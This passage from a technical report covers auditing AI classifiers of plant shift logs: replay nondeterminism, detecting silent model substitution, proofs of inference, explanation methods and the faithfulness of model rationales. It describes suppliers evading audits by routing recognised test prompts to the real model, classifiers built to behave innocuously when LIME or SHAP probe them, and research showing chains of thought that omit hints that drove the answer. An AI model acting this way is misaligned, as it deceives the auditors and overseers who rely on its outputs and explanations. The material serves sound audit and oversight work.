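These rounding differences are tiny and change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but the texts soon had little in common after it. A label is only a few tokens long, so it should seldom change if the model writes nothing before it. But the P-204 schema puts the rationale first, so the output has more chances to diverge before the label. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change the output, especially in reasoning models, which write at length before they answer.

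A supplier may also change a hosted model service without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that suppliers can replace the software or hardware behind a fixed version name, or modify the model itself. Token probabilities reveal even very small changes, such as a single step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned them. A plant whose supplier returns them could send the same few test entries every night and store the probabilities, so that an auditor could see roughly when something changed.

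### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports this as a reduction in throughput of about 61.5%, but that is the increase in time, and throughput fell by about 38%. The team behind SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

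On a shared server, one customer's need for identical outputs can slow down everyone else's requests. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 required identical outputs, total throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use slower routines. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and redoes any part that differs, so the extra computation depends on how many requests require identical outputs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues instead process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the fixed-order routines.

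A plant that runs its own model on shift logs probably doesn't need any of this. It handles about 33 entries a day (12,000 a year), so it can process them one at a time. It should also switch off the reuse of stored results from earlier prompts, because that can change the order of the sums too. *Vosti* (2026) warns that fixing the GPU routines isn't enough if they get different inputs from the scheduler or the cache. Identical outputs would remove one of the objections to language models in the draft Annex 22, but not the others.

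Even then, the results may change on other equipment. The guarantee from Zhao, Yang and colleagues doesn't cover different hardware, number formats or versions of the GPU routines. A plant that wants to repeat a 2026 run in 2031 should therefore keep the complete software installation and a GPU of the same type.

### How closely a replay has to match

When an auditor suspects tampering, the standard to use is a character-for-character match between the recorded text and what the model writes when rerun. The P-204 label has only nine possible values, so a forged label could match by chance, but an edited rationale almost certainly wouldn't. This test works only if the plant controls the batch size, software and hardware, because otherwise genuine records will fail too.

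Reproducing the label is enough for most audits of how the plant handled its entries. If the procedure sends every "equipment degradation" entry to a supervisor, it doesn't matter whether the model wrote "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear" or "Seal leakage suggests wear".

The loosest standard is the same distribution of labels, meaning that the model gives each label about as often as before. It is the right standard for checking whether a supplier still serves the same model, and for any classifier that runs at a temperature above 0, where chance affects each answer. If a model labelled an entry "routine work" in 70 of 100 runs in January and in 40 of 100 in December, chance can hardly explain the difference, so something has changed. The comparison has to be entry by entry, because changes in opposite directions can leave the totals the same. Comparing distributions can't show whether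 someone altered a particular record.

Similar tests exist for text. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks 200 replies against the model the supplier claims to run, which costs less than $0.16 in supplier charges. When a different model wrote one reply in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier could try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. Old shift-log entries make good test prompts because they look like the plant's normal requests.

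### An example with 200 stored inputs

Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the year's 12,000 records at random and has the plant run each input ten times. The plant spreads the runs over several days because, if it ran them back to back on an idle server, the batch size would never change and it would just be repeating the same computation ten times.

In 194 cases, all ten runs give the recorded label. The other six are:

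| Entry | Recorded label | Other label in the replay | Runs with the recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P-118 packing dripping, within limits" | Routine work | Equipment degradation | 9 of 10 |
| "V-31 stiff, greased" | Routine work | Equipment degradation | 8 of 10 |
| "Gas smell near C-7, gone by 03:00" | Safety event | Equipment degradation | 6 of 10 |
| "F-12 changed early" | Routine work | Equipment degradation | 5 of 10 |
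| "E-9 noisy again?" | Equipment degradation | Undecided | 3 of 10 |
| "PRV-6 lifted, reset" | Safety event | Routine work | 0 of 10 |

The PRV-6 entry needs a different explanation from the rest because its replays agree with each other but not with the record. The auditor first checks whether the replays used the same input, instructions, schema and software as the original run, and finds that the plant has since updated the program that expands abbreviations. The old version expanded "PRV" to "pressure relief valve", but the new one expands it to "pressure reducing valve", which makes the entry look harmless. With the old version, all ten runs give "safety event", as recorded. The record was genuine, and the plant has discovered a fault in the new version that affects current classifications.

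If the mismatch had remained, the plant should have added more runs. A label that the model gives one time in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, but only about a 0.2% chance of not appearing in 60. If the label still hadn't appeared, the auditor would have had good reason to check whether someone had altered the record by comparing it with the gateway's log and the raw output.

For the other five entries, the recorded label is one the model gives on replay, so there is no reason here to suspect tampering, even for E-9. But these labels depended partly on something other than the entry, such as the load on the server, so the plant should treat them as undecided. It shouldn't simply switch to the majority label, since agreement between runs was a poor guide to correctness in Cook and Song's comparison. A person should read all five, starting with the gas smell, because the other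 label would have kept a possible leak off the list of safety events.

The plant adds the result for the gas smell as a new entry:

```json
{
  "replay_id": "RP-26-0093",
  "replay_of": "CR-26-007315",
  "replay_dates": "2026-12-01/2026-12-04",
  "same_as_original": ["input", "preprocessing", "instructions", "schema", "model_name"],
  "not_known": ["supplier_hardware", "batch_size"],
  "runs": 10,
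  "label_counts": {"safety_event": 6, "equipment_degradation": 4},
  "runs_with_identical_text": 2,
  "result": "label_unstable",
  "action": "sent_to_reviewer"
}
```

Five unstable labels in 200 suggest that between about 1.1% and 5.7% of the year's labels, or roughly 130 to 690 records, would fail the same test. The true number of unstable labels is probably higher, because a label that changes in one run out of twenty has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

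### When the supplier retires the model

The P-204 record lists a hosted model from October 2025. Once the supplier withdraws that model, the plant can't run it again, even with complete provenance records. The auditor should then write "not reproducible, model retired" rather than "not reproduced", which would suggest that someone had tried and got a different label.

The plant can prepare for this by running a random sample of stored inputs through the old model ten times each before the withdrawal date, and having an outside service timestamp the results. It should also run the same inputs through the successor to learn which kinds of entry the new model labels differently. A later auditor can't use the successor to verify the old records, because a match would show only that the two models agree.

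A model with open weights, which anyone can download, remains available if the plant keeps the weights file on site. An auditor can compare the file's hash with the one in the record and run the model for as long as the hardware works. The plant has to buy and maintain that hardware. The model will also fall behind newer ones, but the plant can use a newer one for daily work and keep the old one for audits. A hosted service is easier to run and may classify better, but open weights are safer for records that have to remain checkable for longer than the supplier promises to keep the model.

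A plant can also pay a supplier to run an open model and keep its own copy for checking. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of the model's internal values that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The plant recomputes the values with its own copy and compares them with the fingerprint. In tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

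### Proving which model ran

If the supplier keeps its model's weights secret, the plant can't recompute a past classification. A signed receipt from the supplier doesn't solve this. As *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out, the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

In hardware attestation, the processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of which software it has loaded. According to Song, the customer then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing. The method also ties the supplier to particular GPUs. Its protection is probably good enough for maintenance logs, since few people would attack a chip to alter an equipment label.

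A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights gave a particular reply to a particular prompt, without requiring trust in the chip maker. The supplier produces the proof and publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the supplier to those weights. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights, so a plant that stored it could still verify a label's origin after the model is retired. The proof doesn't show when the model ran, so the record still needs a timestamp.

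These proofs are expensive but no longer out of reach. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype meant to detect, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes another model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs for a model with 400 billion parameters:

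- **Computing:** about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.
- **Setup:** 39 minutes per model, which covers about 16 million requests.
- **Each proof:** 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens, and about 17 seconds to check.

According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most probable one after the given text. That could be enough for a classifier whose label is a single token. But if constrained decoding blocked the model's most probable token because it was not on the plant's list, the recorded label would differ from the token the proof covers.

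Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the plant's prompts were that long, proofs for all 12,000 entries would cost about $770 a year and take up about 1.7 terabytes. Sable suits only open-weight models, because its proofs gradually reveal the weights. The proofs also apply to a version of the model that computes with whole numbers. On a standard text, this version picked the same next token as the original in only 86.3% of positions. The plant would have to use this version in daily work and test its accuracy there. In return, the plant would get identical text on any hardware, because the order of addition doesn't matter for whole numbers.

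Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Song's system leaves the supplier's normal software in place and checks random samples of the computation, but by default a supplier could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work on a model with 7 billion parameters from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds. Its security depends on both cryptography and an assumption about how far apart different models' internal values are.

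A plant with open weights on site can let the auditor run the model, which takes almost no resources. Proofs are most useful for hosted models with secret weights, and a plant could limit them to the labels with the most serious consequences, such as those that decide whether an alarm reaches the control room.

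## Choosing a form of explanation

A proof of inference can show that a particular model produced the P-204 label, but not what in the entry led the model to it. The record needs an explanation to show that. The plant can choose from several forms of explanation, which differ in the resources they require, the classifiers they suit and what an auditor can conclude from them.

### Shapley values for sensor readings

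Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP's formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a classifier scores the risk of a bearing fault on P-204 from two readings:

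| Readings available to the model | Fault score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Vibration only | 0.5 |
| Temperature only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the vibration reading first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Adding it after temperature raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Vibration's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.55. Temperature adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both readings and the score with neither.

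For n inputs, the value of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula has three properties together: the values add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But an auditor who sees only the values 0.55 and 0.25 can't tell that the combination of the two readings mattered. Alone, the readings add 0.4 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 comes from their combination, and the formula splits it equally between them.

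The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so a model with 20 sensors needs 524,288 comparisons per sensor. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes the exact values much faster, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). For other models, the software takes samples. Explaining 9,000 credit records took about 24 hours on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds each, in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

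Sampling can also make the explanation change from one run to the next. On those credit records, with one type of neural network, the top input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, although the model, the record and the prediction were the same. On two smaller datasets, the top input stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. A plant that uses sampled values should run the method several times and store the spread of results, because vibration could rank first in one run and temperature in the next.

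### Baselines and correlated sensors

A model trained on two readings usually can't run with only one, so SHAP replaces the missing reading with values from other records. Changing these records, called the baseline, can completely change the explanation.

An input's Shapley value depends on the baseline used for comparison. In a linear model with independent inputs, the value is the input's weight times the difference between its reading and the baseline average. Suppose the weight for vibration is 0.1 per mm/s and pump P-204 vibrates at 6 mm/s. Compared with healthy pumps that average 2 mm/s, vibration's Shapley value is +0.4. Compared with pumps awaiting repair that average 7 mm/s, it is −0.1. Both values are correct. The first helps explain why P-204 scores higher than a healthy pump, and the second helps explain why it scores lower than a pump already due for repair.

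*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting the baseline with the attribution. Healthy pumps of the same type are a sensible baseline for a pump fault classifier, since engineers usually want to know what is unusual about the pump being classified.

Sensors that rise and fall together cause another difficulty. A worn bearing, for example, usually vibrates more and runs hotter. By default, SHAP's general-purpose version fills in a missing reading without regard to the others (*RelShap* (2026)), so the model may have to score a pump with strong vibration and a cold bearing. Its training data contains few or no such pumps, so it has to extrapolate (*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024)).

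The alternative is to fill in only temperatures that occur with that level of vibration. This keeps the inputs realistic but spreads credit between related sensors, so a sensor that the model ignores can get a positive value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the default for explaining why the model made a prediction, and the alternative for learning how the variables in the data are related. Auditors are normally asking about the model, so they should use the default and treat the values with caution where two sensors' readings are closely correlated.

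Neither version shows what would happen to the machine. Sarpong and Commey list causal readings of attributions as a common mistake. An attribution of 0.25 for temperature doesn't mean that cooling the bearing would make a fault less likely.

### LIME and attribution for text

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model near one input with a much simpler one:

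1. It makes many copies of the input with random parts removed.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a short linear formula to the resulting scores, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation.

For the pump entry, the copies would include "P-204 weeping, gland" and "seal tightened, watch". If "equipment degradation" scored high in the copies with "P-204" and low in the rest, the tag would get the largest coefficient, and a reader would see that the mention of a leak hardly affected the score.

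Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, and about ten minutes to explain one by an image network. With a hosted language model, the main cost is the calls. The pump entry has eight words, so the software can try all 256 ways of keeping or removing them and calculate exact Shapley values. Kong, Youssef and colleagues paid between $0.42 and $1.42 per 1,000 classifications of short network messages in *Large Language Models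 as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026). At those prices, explaining 12,000 eight-word entries this way would cost about $1,300 to $4,400. A 20-word entry has over a million combinations, so the software would have to sample them.

If a language model writes a rationale before the label, each altered copy leads to a new rationale, and the score may change because of that rationale as well as the missing word. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. A plant can still use attribution to look for crude dependence on a tag or a name, but shouldn't read much into small differences in attribution between words.

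*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's random sampling also makes its coefficients uncertain. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that classifiers can be designed to make both methods give misleading explanations. Their classifiers decided real cases by race or gender but gave innocuous outputs when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.

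### Heat maps for inspection images

A heat map colours the parts of a photograph that contributed to the label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compares three ways of making these maps, mainly on images of semiconductor wafers.

**Grad-CAM** suits convolutional networks, which turn a photograph into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a bright spot. For each map in a late layer, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "crack" would rise if the map's values rose slightly, and averages this over all positions to get the map's weight. At each position, it then multiplies the maps' values by their weights, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

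heat = max(0, Σ weight(k) × map(k))

Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. At the edge of a weld, their values are 4 and 1, so the heat is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. At a reflection, their values are 1 and 5, which gives 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Because this result is negative, the heat is set to zero. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM takes little compute, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the plant must have access to the network's internals. Its heatmap can also be coarse. One network that Jia and colleagues tested ends in a 2 × 2 grid, so each cell covers a quarter of the wafer.

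**Attention rollout** suits vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and calculate, in each layer, how much each patch draws on the others. These weights are called attention. An extra element, the class token, gathers the information from which the network chooses the label. In each layer, rollout averages the network's parallel sets of attention weights into one matrix A. It then mixes A equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information each patch carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results for all the layers:

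R = (½A₁₂ + ½I) × … × (½A₁ + ½I)

The class token's row in R gives each patch's value in the heat map. Jia and colleagues' transformer had 12 layers and 256 patches. Rollout needs only the attention weights from the run that produced the label, so it takes almost no extra computation. However, the map is the same for every label, so it can't show why the network chose "scratch" over "edge ring".

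**RISE** works with any image classifier that returns a score, including a supplier's hosted model. It masks random parts of the image, runs the classifier and repeats this thousands of times. The heat map is the average of all the masks, weighted by their scores, so areas that were visible when the score was high appear bright. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image. Explaining every image from a camera that takes one photograph a second would require 4,000 extra runs per second, so a plant would probably keep RISE for disputed images and audit samples.

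RISE needs a baseline as well, because something has to replace the hidden pixels. Zero is a natural choice for wafer images, where it is the background value. For ordinary photographs, Sarpong and Commey consider zero almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image. On a weld, for example, a black patch of zeros could look like a large pore.

Jia and colleagues found that a map's measured faithfulness depends on the combination of network, explanation method and replacement for hidden pixels, so a method that worked on one camera system needs testing again on the next. Even a faithful map shows only where the network found something, so a highlighted weld edge could indicate a crack, a shadow or a chalk mark. Maps built from patches also miss properties of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of patches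 can explain. Nor could patches explain why a weld camera rejects overexposed pictures.

### Evidence spans

The evidence span in the P-204 record is "seal weeping", copied word for word from the entry. Kong and colleagues used such spans in a system that sorts messages on Modbus, a protocol for industrial controllers, into "normal" and "critical". Software first turned each message into a few short codes, such as `FC:129` for the type of command. One call to GPT-4o returned the label, a confidence score and a one-sentence rationale. A second call received the codes and the label, and had to copy the codes that supported the label. It could not change the label.

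The `span_in_input` check in the P-204 record is an ordinary text search that takes almost no compute. In Kong and colleagues' tests, every span appeared in its message. The check rules out invented evidence, so spans are a good default for log entries. They also suit sensor tables if the model cites a field's name and value, but they don't suit photographs.

The check confirms only that the quoted words appear in the entry. For example, "seal weeping" appears in the P-204 entry, but the label depended on the tag. A span can also mislead if it is too short, as when "seal weeping" is taken from "no seal weeping seen". The plant should therefore store the span's position and show reviewers the whole entry with the span highlighted.

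### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell discussed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way for people to understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different one next time. For P-204, a useful counterfactual would be "if the tag were P-311 instead of P-204, the label would be 'routine work'".

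In the two-sensor example, suppose the plant raises an alarm at scores of 0.6 or more. Replacing the vibration reading with a baseline value lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, and replacing the temperature reading lowers it to 0.5. Either change alone would cancel the alarm, so both counterfactuals are true. A record that contained only the temperature counterfactual would make vibration look irrelevant, although vibration's Shapley value is more than twice that of temperature.

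Finding a good counterfactual can take many runs of the classifier. For sensor data, the software has to look for small changes that could occur in practice. According to *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026), some methods for signals over time change only one continuous stretch, which keeps the altered signal realistic. For text, a language model can propose the edit, but when Kong and colleagues applied the edits that their model suggested, the label changed in only 23.43% of cases. Software should therefore make each proposed change and store the counterfactual only if the label differs, which takes a single run of the classifier to check.

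A confirmed counterfactual is strong evidence of how the model responds to that one change. Like an attribution, it is not evidence about the machine. For example, unplugging the vibration sensor might also cancel the alarm, but it wouldn't fix a fault in the machine.

### Written rationales

Rationales are the easiest explanations for operators to read and the cheapest to get from a language model. How an auditor should treat one depends partly on when the model wrote it:

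- **Before the label:** The rationale can influence the label, but it may still leave out what mattered most, as experiments on models' written reasoning have shown.
- **After the label, in the same output:** The rationale can't have influenced the label. Kong and colleagues' first call had this order.
- **In a second call:** The model receives the input and the label and writes a case for the label. It would usually write one for a wrong label too. The advantage is that asking for an explanation can't change the classification.

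An auditor can check the order in the raw output. If a plant uses a second call, it should record that call's model and instructions separately.

### Interpretable models

All the explanations so far are added to a model that people can't read, either by a separate method or as text. The plant can instead choose a classifier whose workings people can follow directly. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

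A short decision tree for P-204 might have the rule "if vibration is above 7 mm/s and the bearing is hotter than 85 °C, label it a bearing fault". The record would contain the two readings, the rule and the tree's version. An auditor could apply the rule by hand and get the same label. The rule is a faithful explanation because it produced the label, and providing it takes no extra computation. However, an auditor can follow the model only while it stays small. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can understand a linear model in which hundreds of inputs contribute.

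### Fixed rules that combine quoted findings

For free text, a plant can divide the work between a language model and ordinary code. The model answers narrow questions and quotes the entry for each "yes", and the code applies the plant's coding manual to the answers:

| Question | Quote | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the entry report a leak? | "seal weeping" | Yes |
| Did someone adjust the gland? | "gland tightened" | Yes |
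| Does the entry report that the leak continued afterwards? | None | No |

With no continuing leak, the manual's rule on gland adjustments gives the label "routine work", which the original classifier missed. The rule doesn't use the tag P-204, but the tag could still affect the model's answers. The third answer is also disputable, because a model might take "watch next shift" to mean that the seal was still leaking, but a reviewer would at least see which answer to question.

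Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe a system of this type that rates the maturity of AI projects from written descriptions. The scale runs from 1, for ideas without experiments, to 9, for systems in sustained and monitored use. The rating takes four steps:

1. A language model called the evidence expert proposes a level, based on the most realistic setting in which the project has shown results.
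2. Six other calls each look for one kind of gap, such as poor data quality or unclear legal rights to the data. Each returns a cap of 9 (no gap), 6 or 4, and has to support any cap below 9 with a word-for-word quotation.
3. Ordinary code takes the lowest of the proposed level and the six caps. It also limits projects in regulated fields to 7 if the description mentions no certification.
4. A final call, the chief expert, reviews the results and proposes its own level. Code takes the lower of this level and the result of step 3, so the chief expert can reduce the rating but never raise it.

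For one test document, a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the evidence expert proposed level 5. The data-quality expert capped the level at 4, quoting a passage that said the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced. The code returned the lower value, 4, and the chief expert confirmed it. A single call to the same model, with the same scale, had given the thesis a 5 and reported no gaps.

The explanation "level 4 because of the data-quality cap" is faithful by construction, but only for the steps after the experts' verdicts. The proposed level, the presence and severity of a gap, and any reduction by the chief expert are judgements by a language model. For another thesis, the evidence expert proposed level 7 because the model was publicly available online, which Vasquez and colleagues themselves call debatable. A cap of 4 happened to hide the error. The evidence expert may also paraphrase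 its evidence, so a text search can't check all of it.

A plant that copies this design should change how it handles failures. RAIL treats an unreadable answer from a gap expert as "no gap", so that a technical fault can't lower a rating. In a classifier for safety events, the same rule would record a failed call as "no hazard found", so the entry should go to a person instead.

The evidence for RAIL is thin. Vasquez and colleagues tested it on ten theses, with one model and no expert ratings to compare against. RAIL agreed with the single call on eight theses and took about 131 seconds per document, compared with 22 for the single call. That is acceptable for a few hundred log entries a day but not for a fast alarm system.

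### Whether high-stakes uses need an interpretable model

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that explanations added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and that they show correlations rather than the original computation. A plant's auditor therefore has to test every added explanation before relying on it, and test again whenever the model changes. With a small decision tree, the auditor can spend that time checking whether the rule is right.

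The usual reply is that simple models can be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. In a safety system, lost accuracy means missed hazards, and a clear explanation doesn't make up for those. Kong and colleagues' results support both sides. They compared GPT-4o with logistic regression, an interpretable model that adds up weighted inputs, on two sets of Modbus traffic:

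| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Share of critical messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | Logistic regression | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| CIC | GPT-4o | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| LeMay | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 100% |
| LeMay | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 100% |

On the first dataset, the interpretable model would have missed about 139 of every 1,000 critical messages, compared with 38 for the complex model. On the second, it found just as many and made fewer mistakes overall. A plant can't know in advance which case it is in, but fitting a logistic regression to existing sensor records takes very little time. It makes sense to start with that and switch to a complex model only if it clearly catches more of the faults that matter.

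Readable rules are harder to apply to images and free text, because the raw inputs mean little to a person. An engineer could not check a rule about the brightness of a single pixel, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that the numbers that text models use to represent words are just as unreadable. Software can first extract something meaningful, such as the length of a crack or a reported leak, and then apply a readable rule to it. The extraction usually depends on a complex model, as in RAIL. For high-stakes labels this is still better than a single opaque decision, because people can check each finding against the photograph or the text entry.

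### Matching the explanation to the task

| Task | Form of explanation | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Score faults from a few sensors with a small tree or linear model | The model's own rule or sum | These readings and this rule produced the label |
| Score faults from many sensors with a complex model | SHAP values with their baseline | Compared with this baseline, vibration added this much to the score |
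| Find crude dependence on single words in a text classifier | LIME, or Shapley values over the words | Removing this word tends to lower the score for the label |
| Inspect welds with a convolutional network | Grad-CAM | Patterns in this area raised the score for "crack" |
| Inspect parts with a vision transformer | Attention rollout | The network drew heavily on these patches, whatever the label |
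| Examine a disputed image, or one that a hosted model classified | RISE | The score tended to be higher when these areas were visible |
| Sort log entries with a language model | Evidence span | The model cited these words, and they are in the entry |
| Find out whether a label depends on one detail, such as a tag | Counterfactual confirmed by a new run | With this detail changed, the model gives a different label |
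| Help a supervisor review an entry quickly | Written rationale | The model wrote this reason at this stage |
| Sort log entries under a written coding manual | Quoted findings combined by fixed rules | Given these findings, the manual requires this label |

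## Why a model's stated reason can differ from what produced its answer

A written rationale sometimes describes how the classifier reached the label, but experiments since 2023 have found many cases where it did not. Supervisors will often assume that it does.

### How a model produces a label and a reason

A language model picks each token from probabilities that it computes through dozens of layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called internal states or activations, are long lists of numbers. This arithmetic produces both the label for P-204 and the words of its rationale, but no step compares those words with the internal states that led to the label.

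Training doesn't check that a model's stated reason matches what produced its answer. Models learn to write text that resembles what people write and that people rate highly. When a model writes a reason after a label, it makes a new prediction about what a good reason for that label would look like. Engineers have often written about leaking seals and wear together, so a reason linking the two is easy to predict. If the label had been "routine work", the model could have written "Tightening a gland is a normal adjustment" just as fluently.

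Putting the rationale first, as the P-204 schema does, doesn't guarantee that it influences the answer. The dozen earlier P-204 entries in the instructions may make "equipment degradation" the almost certain answer before the model writes the rationale.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause in how these models are built. A model computes many things in parallel, but a written explanation is a single sequence of steps, so it can describe at most part of the computation. The paper cites a study in which Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

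### Biased examples, edited reasoning and planted hints

Most experiments on this question study the chain of thought, the text in which a model appears to reason before it answers. The P-204 rationale is a very short example.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples. They had reordered the options in the examples so the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the position and argued in detail for the wrong answers. The P-204 prompt has the same fault, since its examples pair one tag with one label.

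Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning text in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answers with full reasoning and with none differed less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time. Reasoning was much less necessary on the easiest science set, where the model got 96% right with or without it, than on algebra, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

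In another test, researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's written working and let the model continue from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the working, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. On problems like this one, the written working clearly affects the answer.

On a set of logic questions, the model's reasoning often changed its answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Plant staff therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether their classifier uses its stated reasoning.

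Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the large one. They suspect that a more capable model can more often answer without the written reasoning. They caution that they couldn't observe the model's real reasoning separately, so their tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

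In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed rationale isn't necessarily more accurate about what produced the answer.

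### Hint experiments in 2026

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer for a given question. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The chance variation that affects replays may also have caused some of these switches.

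A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models:

| Developer | Model | Hint acknowledged, second method | Hint acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 90% |
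| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash | 96% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 75% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 85% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 73% |
| AI2 | OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80% | 57% |
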